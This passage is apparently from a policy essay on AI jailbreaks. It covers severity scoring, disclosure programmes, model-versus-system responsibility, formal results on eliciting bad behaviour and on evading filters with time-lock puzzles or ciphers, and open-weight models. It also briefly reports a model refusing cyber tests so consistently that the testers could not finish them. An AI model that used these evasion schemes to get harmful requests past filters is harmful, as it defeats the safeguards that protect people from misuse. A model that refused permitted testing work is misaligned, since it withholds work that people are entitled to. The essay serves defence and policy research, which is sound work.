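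Capability gain therefore helps a company decide which reports to handle first, because fixing one model achieves little while an attacker can switch to another. It is a poor guide to the combined harm all the models make possible, which a government also needs to know. Scorers could reduce the confusion by publishing the date of each score and the tools they compared. They would also need to agree on which tools to include. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this kind of baseline an open question more than a year before the Forum built one into its framework.

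According to Kumari, Microsoft instead says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or a triggered automated action, and not by the technique alone. By that standard, the same jailbreak could be trivial in a chatbot and serious in an agent that can reach customers' records.

### Who decides the score?

Companies usually grade the jailbreaks in their own products, often by rules they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages low scores, because companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that these developers listen, but dispute the severity of findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on a report.

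The people who find jailbreaks also have interests, since a serious rating can bring them money, attention or customers. In the Fable 5 case, nearly everyone who judged the jailbreak had something at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon owned part of Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. Moussouris looked at the report because Anthropic asked her to, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic over the military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. These interests don't make their judgements wrong, but they are a good reason to have an independent person repeat the tests.

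Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their scoring rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a score could then appeal to an independent specialist. If the developer overruled the specialist, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics, so readers could see if a developer regularly scored its own failures too low.

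Even with published rules, scorers could disagree. Anthropic's draft gives a jailbreak the full score for discoverability if it is very easy to find, but allows a score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Amazon's technique took three ordinary words, and Amazon reported it privately, so a scorer could defend either score. A score of zero would also give a company a lower severity rating for keeping its researchers quiet.

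A severity score also depends on how far the researcher tested the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that looking for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protection for security research may not cover jailbreaks. A cautious researcher may therefore stop at a harmless demonstration. If the company scores only that demonstration, it may find no capability gain from a jailbreak that could have provided a large one.

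### How outside researchers report jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay for findings related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can't read the rules the company will use to score their reports. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's permission, even after the company has fixed them.

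Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, on HackerOne, is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other companies whose models have the same weakness, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, sees the programme as a sign that companies now take jailbreaks more seriously, and notes that ChatGPT's general bug bounty still excludes them. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber channel because of government pressure. Their reason is that Anthropic still requires an NDA for weapons, an equally dangerous subject.

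Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offer less, and exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad reply but had no way to describe a technique. They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

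Companies may have a legal reason to stay silent, since a record of a reported danger could help someone who later sues them for negligence. But a researcher who gets no answer may sell the jailbreak or publish it on social media, where criminals can use it before anyone has fixed it.

NDAs do prevent early publication, but critics object that they are too broad and never expire. In ordinary software security, a researcher traditionally keeps a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixes it, then publishes. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has passed reports of flaws to all affected companies and arranged when to make them public, so no single company can suppress a report.

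Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would take reports all year, score them by one set of rules, and alert every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at the same time. It would also pay researchers from a fund that the developers would share. If it had existed in June, officials could have had an independent score for Amazon's finding before they decided what to do. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers don't have to respond to them.

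A period of secrecy helps only if the developer can use it to repair the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It helps much less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

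## Is a jailbreak a fault of the model or of the system around it?

When the bookshop's assistant names the thief in *The Moonstone*, the model has written something that its training should have prevented. But the output filter also let the answer through, and nobody acted on the customer's earlier attempts. People who blame the whole system argue roughly as follows:

1. No model refuses every request that it should.
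2. A harmful answer usually does damage only after further steps, such as sending an email or running a program.
3. Other components can detect or stop those steps.
4. So if a jailbreak leads to harm, several components have failed.

People who blame the model reply that it may be running with no other safeguards. Where there are filters, they are usually language models that an attacker can fool too.

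### The argument for blaming the system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known version of this argument in 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They point out that a model often lacks the information it would need to recognise misuse. A phishing email, for example, may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, to be where attackers use a model's output.

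Nobody needs a jailbreak to get an email like that. Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks may be fixable, but their argument would still apply to a model that never broke a rule, so it supports the third premise better than the first.

They accept that the second premise has exceptions. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The premise is also weaker for agents, because the model itself carries out the further steps. One of their examples has also become weaker since 2024, when they wrote that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Someone still has to do that work outside the model, but by 2026 Anthropic thought Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop such a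 weapon.

The conclusion also uses "failed" both for a filter that misses the thief's name and for a shop that never installed a filter. The filter did fail at its job, but the shop made a choice, which may be reasonable when the secrets are the endings of old novels.

Public security bodies now give advice that fits the system view. David C described language models as "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that they can't fix it in a language model. When the model processes text from an outsider, it should therefore have only that outsider's privileges. If a business can't tolerate the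 remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

This advice concerns prompt injection, where an honest deployer controls the tools. It helps less against a user who only wants text, such as the name of the thief.

### Can training remove every harmful answer?

There is some mathematical support for the premise that no model refuses perfectly. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated. They treat a model as a mixture of two components:

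*P* = α*P*<sub>−</sub> + (1 − α)*P*<sub>+</sub>

*P* is the probability that the model writes a particular text. *P*<sub>−</sub> is a component that behaves badly, and *P*<sub>+</sub> is one that behaves well. α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt, and safety training makes it smaller.

A prompt changes the weights. If it consists of sentences that the bad component would be much more likely to write, each sentence is evidence that the text comes from that component, and the model's next words follow it more closely. The strength of this evidence is β, the minimum average difference between the log-probabilities that the two components give to such a sentence. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and prove that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, can bring the model's average score within ε of the bad component's level:

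length = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

Suppose α is about two in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, with α and β within the ranges estimated for Llama models. The formula then gives a prompt of about 2.4 sentences. If the developer makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the prompt needs to be only about 0.7 sentences longer, because its length depends on the logarithm of α. A protective system prompt helps more, since the length of the attack has to grow in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

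The proof assumes that the bad component stays bad and distinguishable from the good one, whatever the prompt contains. Real models may not separate cleanly into two such components. The proof also assumes that the developer does not adjust the model's internal activity while it is writing, and it covers only the model without filters.

Wolf and colleagues could not extract a bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used its text as prompts for the ordinary version. For the trait of agreeableness, the ordinary model began to behave like the bad copy after roughly three sentences. They also estimated that β was about five times higher for the safety-trained model than for the same model before that training. From this they conjecture that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

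None of this shows how hard a real jailbreak is. To build these prompts, an attacker needs a badly behaved version of the model to copy from, which a customer of a commercial service doesn't have. The prompts are also openly bad text, which should be easier to filter than a cipher. And a model that turns disagreeable can't necessarily give accurate instructions for anything dangerous.

### Can filters make up for the model?

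The third premise relies on other components, and cryptographers have found limits to what filters can do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, base their proof on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times, and after each step keeps only the remainder from dividing by *n*:

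solution = *r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*

The puzzle's maker chooses *n* by multiplying two secret prime numbers, which provide a shortcut. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, a solver must square ten times to get the answer, 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2<sup>10</sup> with 4 and calculate 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. When *n* and *t* are very large, the maker still finishes almost at once, while everyone else needs a long time.

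An attacker could use such a puzzle to get a request past a filter:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the puzzle's solution is the key. The result looks like random data.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely words. The attacker uses the encrypted data instead, and generates a prompt that looks innocent.
3. The target model works back from the words to the data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
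4. The filter has to finish much sooner than the model, so it can't solve the puzzle or tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the data, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. Finally, it requires a model that will carry out the third step, and Ball and colleagues construct one for the purpose. Because such a model can exist, no fast external filter can be guaranteed to work for every model, but the proof doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra or Claude would solve a puzzle hidden in the choice of words.

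An earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concedes that its model may be contrived, but argues that security flaws which seemed artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016. In the team's later experiments, simple ciphers generally helped jailbreak prompts get past two open-weight filters. But those ciphers are much easier to read than a time-lock puzzle, so a better filter could catch many of them.

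A second proof covers output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model. It applies only when the harm is very hard to compute, as it might be for a long business plan that subtly shuts out certain customers. The bookshop's output filter has an easier task, because it only has to find the thief's name.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents this line of research as showing that filtered systems can never be completely safe. That is a fair claim about guarantees, but it doesn't tell us how many attackers will find a hole or how much effort they will need. The proof about fast filters also doesn't cover safeguards that can read the model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probe, and limits on tools can work without recognising a harmful prompt.

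In June 2026, NIST announced a broader result, a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) criticises earlier results, including that of Wolf and colleagues, for relying on strong assumptions. He adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent and sufficiently rich set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

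Vassilev's proof seems to establish less than NIST claims. It shows that guardrails can't verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that could produce a given prompt, but a filter can block a harmful prompt without knowing that length. The proof also doesn't require the service to be useful. A convincing proof would have to, because a service that refused every message would let no jailbreak through.

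NIST's practical advice is sound even without the proof. NIST advises organisations to keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have, and none of the three proofs measures how much an attack requires.

### Open-weight models without a surrounding system

Open-weight models are the clearest problem for the third premise. If the bookshop's customer downloads one and it names the thief, there was no other component that could have failed.

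The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI's full assessment found that the model's safeguards let it help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

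SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, so testers didn't need to jailbreak it for these tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The difference may not come only from the models, since a tester who uses Anthropic's service can run into the service's filters as well as Claude's own refusals.

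An open-weight model is dangerous only if it can do something harmful well. In July 2026, US and UK government testers gave another Chinese model, Kimi K3, 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable proprietary models achieved it an average of 20 times with their safeguards off. Kimi K3 would therefore have been a poor substitute for those models in the most serious attacks, even though its users can remove its safeguards.

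### Better judgement inside the model

A safeguard built into the model comes with it wherever it is used, unless someone removes it. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, and many will configure their filters badly or not at all. If the developer taught the model to recognise a disguised request for a book's ending, every bookshop using it would benefit.

Ball and colleagues argue that if a filter is as capable as the model, the developer has to make sure that the filter itself behaves well, which is the same problem the developer had with the model. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that intelligence can't be separated from judgement.

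Strong outer layers can also hide a weak model. FAR.AI's comparison, for example, couldn't separate Claude Fable 5's own resistance to jailbreaks from the protection its filters added. If a bookshop's filter blocks every question about how a book ends, the shop may not discover that its new model would answer those questions until a software update turns the filter off.

However, good judgement can't replace missing information, such as whether a customer who claims to be a teacher is one. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern is that the model may lack facts about the user, while Ball and colleagues' is that the filter may be unable to understand the request. An operator can reduce both problems by giving a capable model some of what the operator knows about the account, as OpenAI does when Astra applies stricter limits to users it has flagged.

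*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous information out of the model by cleaning its training data. Vassilev's classification of guardrails includes this as one of four layers, along with safeguards on the model, the application and the infrastructure. It is especially attractive for open-weight models, because someone who removes a model's refusals can access the information it learned in training but still has to supply anything that was left out.

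The formula from Wolf and colleagues helps explain the appeal of filtering the training data. As α approaches zero, the prompt length needed to guarantee a successful attack grows without limit, and if α is exactly zero, the proof no longer applies. Ordinary safety training makes harmful answers rarer. Filtering could in principle remove the model's ability to give them, though a developer would struggle to show that nothing relevant remained in the data.

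If a developer removes every summary of *The Moonstone* from the pre-training data, the model may still learn the thief's name from a passing remark in an essay about detective fiction. Even if it doesn't, the customer could paste in the last chapters and ask for an explanation, or the assistant could look up the plot with a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against an attacker who doesn't have the missing material and can't easily find it.

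Removing dangerous material from training data is easier for some subjects than for others. A developer can look for documents about a particular pathogen, although removing them may make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. Hacking is harder to isolate, because a model that learns to repair software also learns much of how to find flaws in it.

### When an attacker can switch services

The system around a jailbreak also includes other companies' models. An attacker whom one service refuses can try another, so what matters to him is the cheapest service that can do the job:

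attacker's cost = lowest cost among sufficiently capable services

Suppose a jailbreak costs $1,000 to find on one company's model and $200 on a rival's. If the first company improves its safeguards until the cost reaches $10,000, the attacker still pays $200. The improvement matters only if the rival's model isn't good enough for what the attacker wants. FAR.AI's results suggest that, for any task both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 can do, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 would have been the cheaper option.

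It's hard to know how many attackers switch to another company's system, because the company that refused them can't tell an attacker who leaves from a customer who lost interest. Attackers who switch may also be able to reuse the same method. Vassilev told NIST that when attackers find a flaw in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in other systems with the same weakness. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the reporting of security flaws, therefore calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

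If attackers will eventually be able to download a similar model, the safeguards on a closed model mainly delay them. By CAISI's comparison, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities came out about four months after Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI had judged an earlier open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber, according to *Policy Pulse*. Software companies can use those months to find and fix flaws before more attackers can look for them.

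Developers may also copy each other's models through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. A filter that blocks only harmful answers wouldn't prevent such distillation, because a model can also learn programming from harmless answers.

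### What developers, deployers and governments control

A developer chooses the training data, trains the model and decides whether to release its weights. If it also hosts the model, it controls the hosted service's filters and monitoring. A deployer, such as the bookshop, chooses the model and decides what data and tools the assistant gets. If the deployer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it also takes over access control, logging, monitoring and red-teaming, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out.

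| Typical failure | Layer | Who can best prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers in cipher what it would refuse in English | Safety training | Developer |
| A filter misses a disguised reply | Filter | Whoever hosts the model |
| A planted email gets the assistant to send out customer records | Tool permissions | Deployer |
| Nobody notices forty attempts from one account | Monitoring | Host, with the deployer's account records |
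| A user removes the refusals from a downloaded model | Training data and release decision | Developer, before release |
| A researcher can't safely report a jailbreak | Disclosure | Developers, with legal protection from governments |
| An attacker moves to a weaker service | Market | Developers together, and governments |
| A phishing email reaches its victim | Defences outside the AI system | Email providers and the victim's employer |

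Some failures have more than one cause. For example, better training by the developer might also have stopped the planted email. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the guidance addresses the organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate these agents.

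Governments can test models, require companies to report misuse and protect researchers who look for jailbreaks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have supported reward programmes for people who find ways past safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A government can restrict a hosted model within hours, as the US did with Fable 5, but it has no practical way to recall copies people have already downloaded.

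Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also cite the legal principle of the least-cost avoider, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For the bookshop's mailbox, that is probably the shop, which only has to change some permissions. For an open-weight model with dangerous abilities, it is probably the developer, but only until the weights are released. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, because of the new model's cybersecurity risk.
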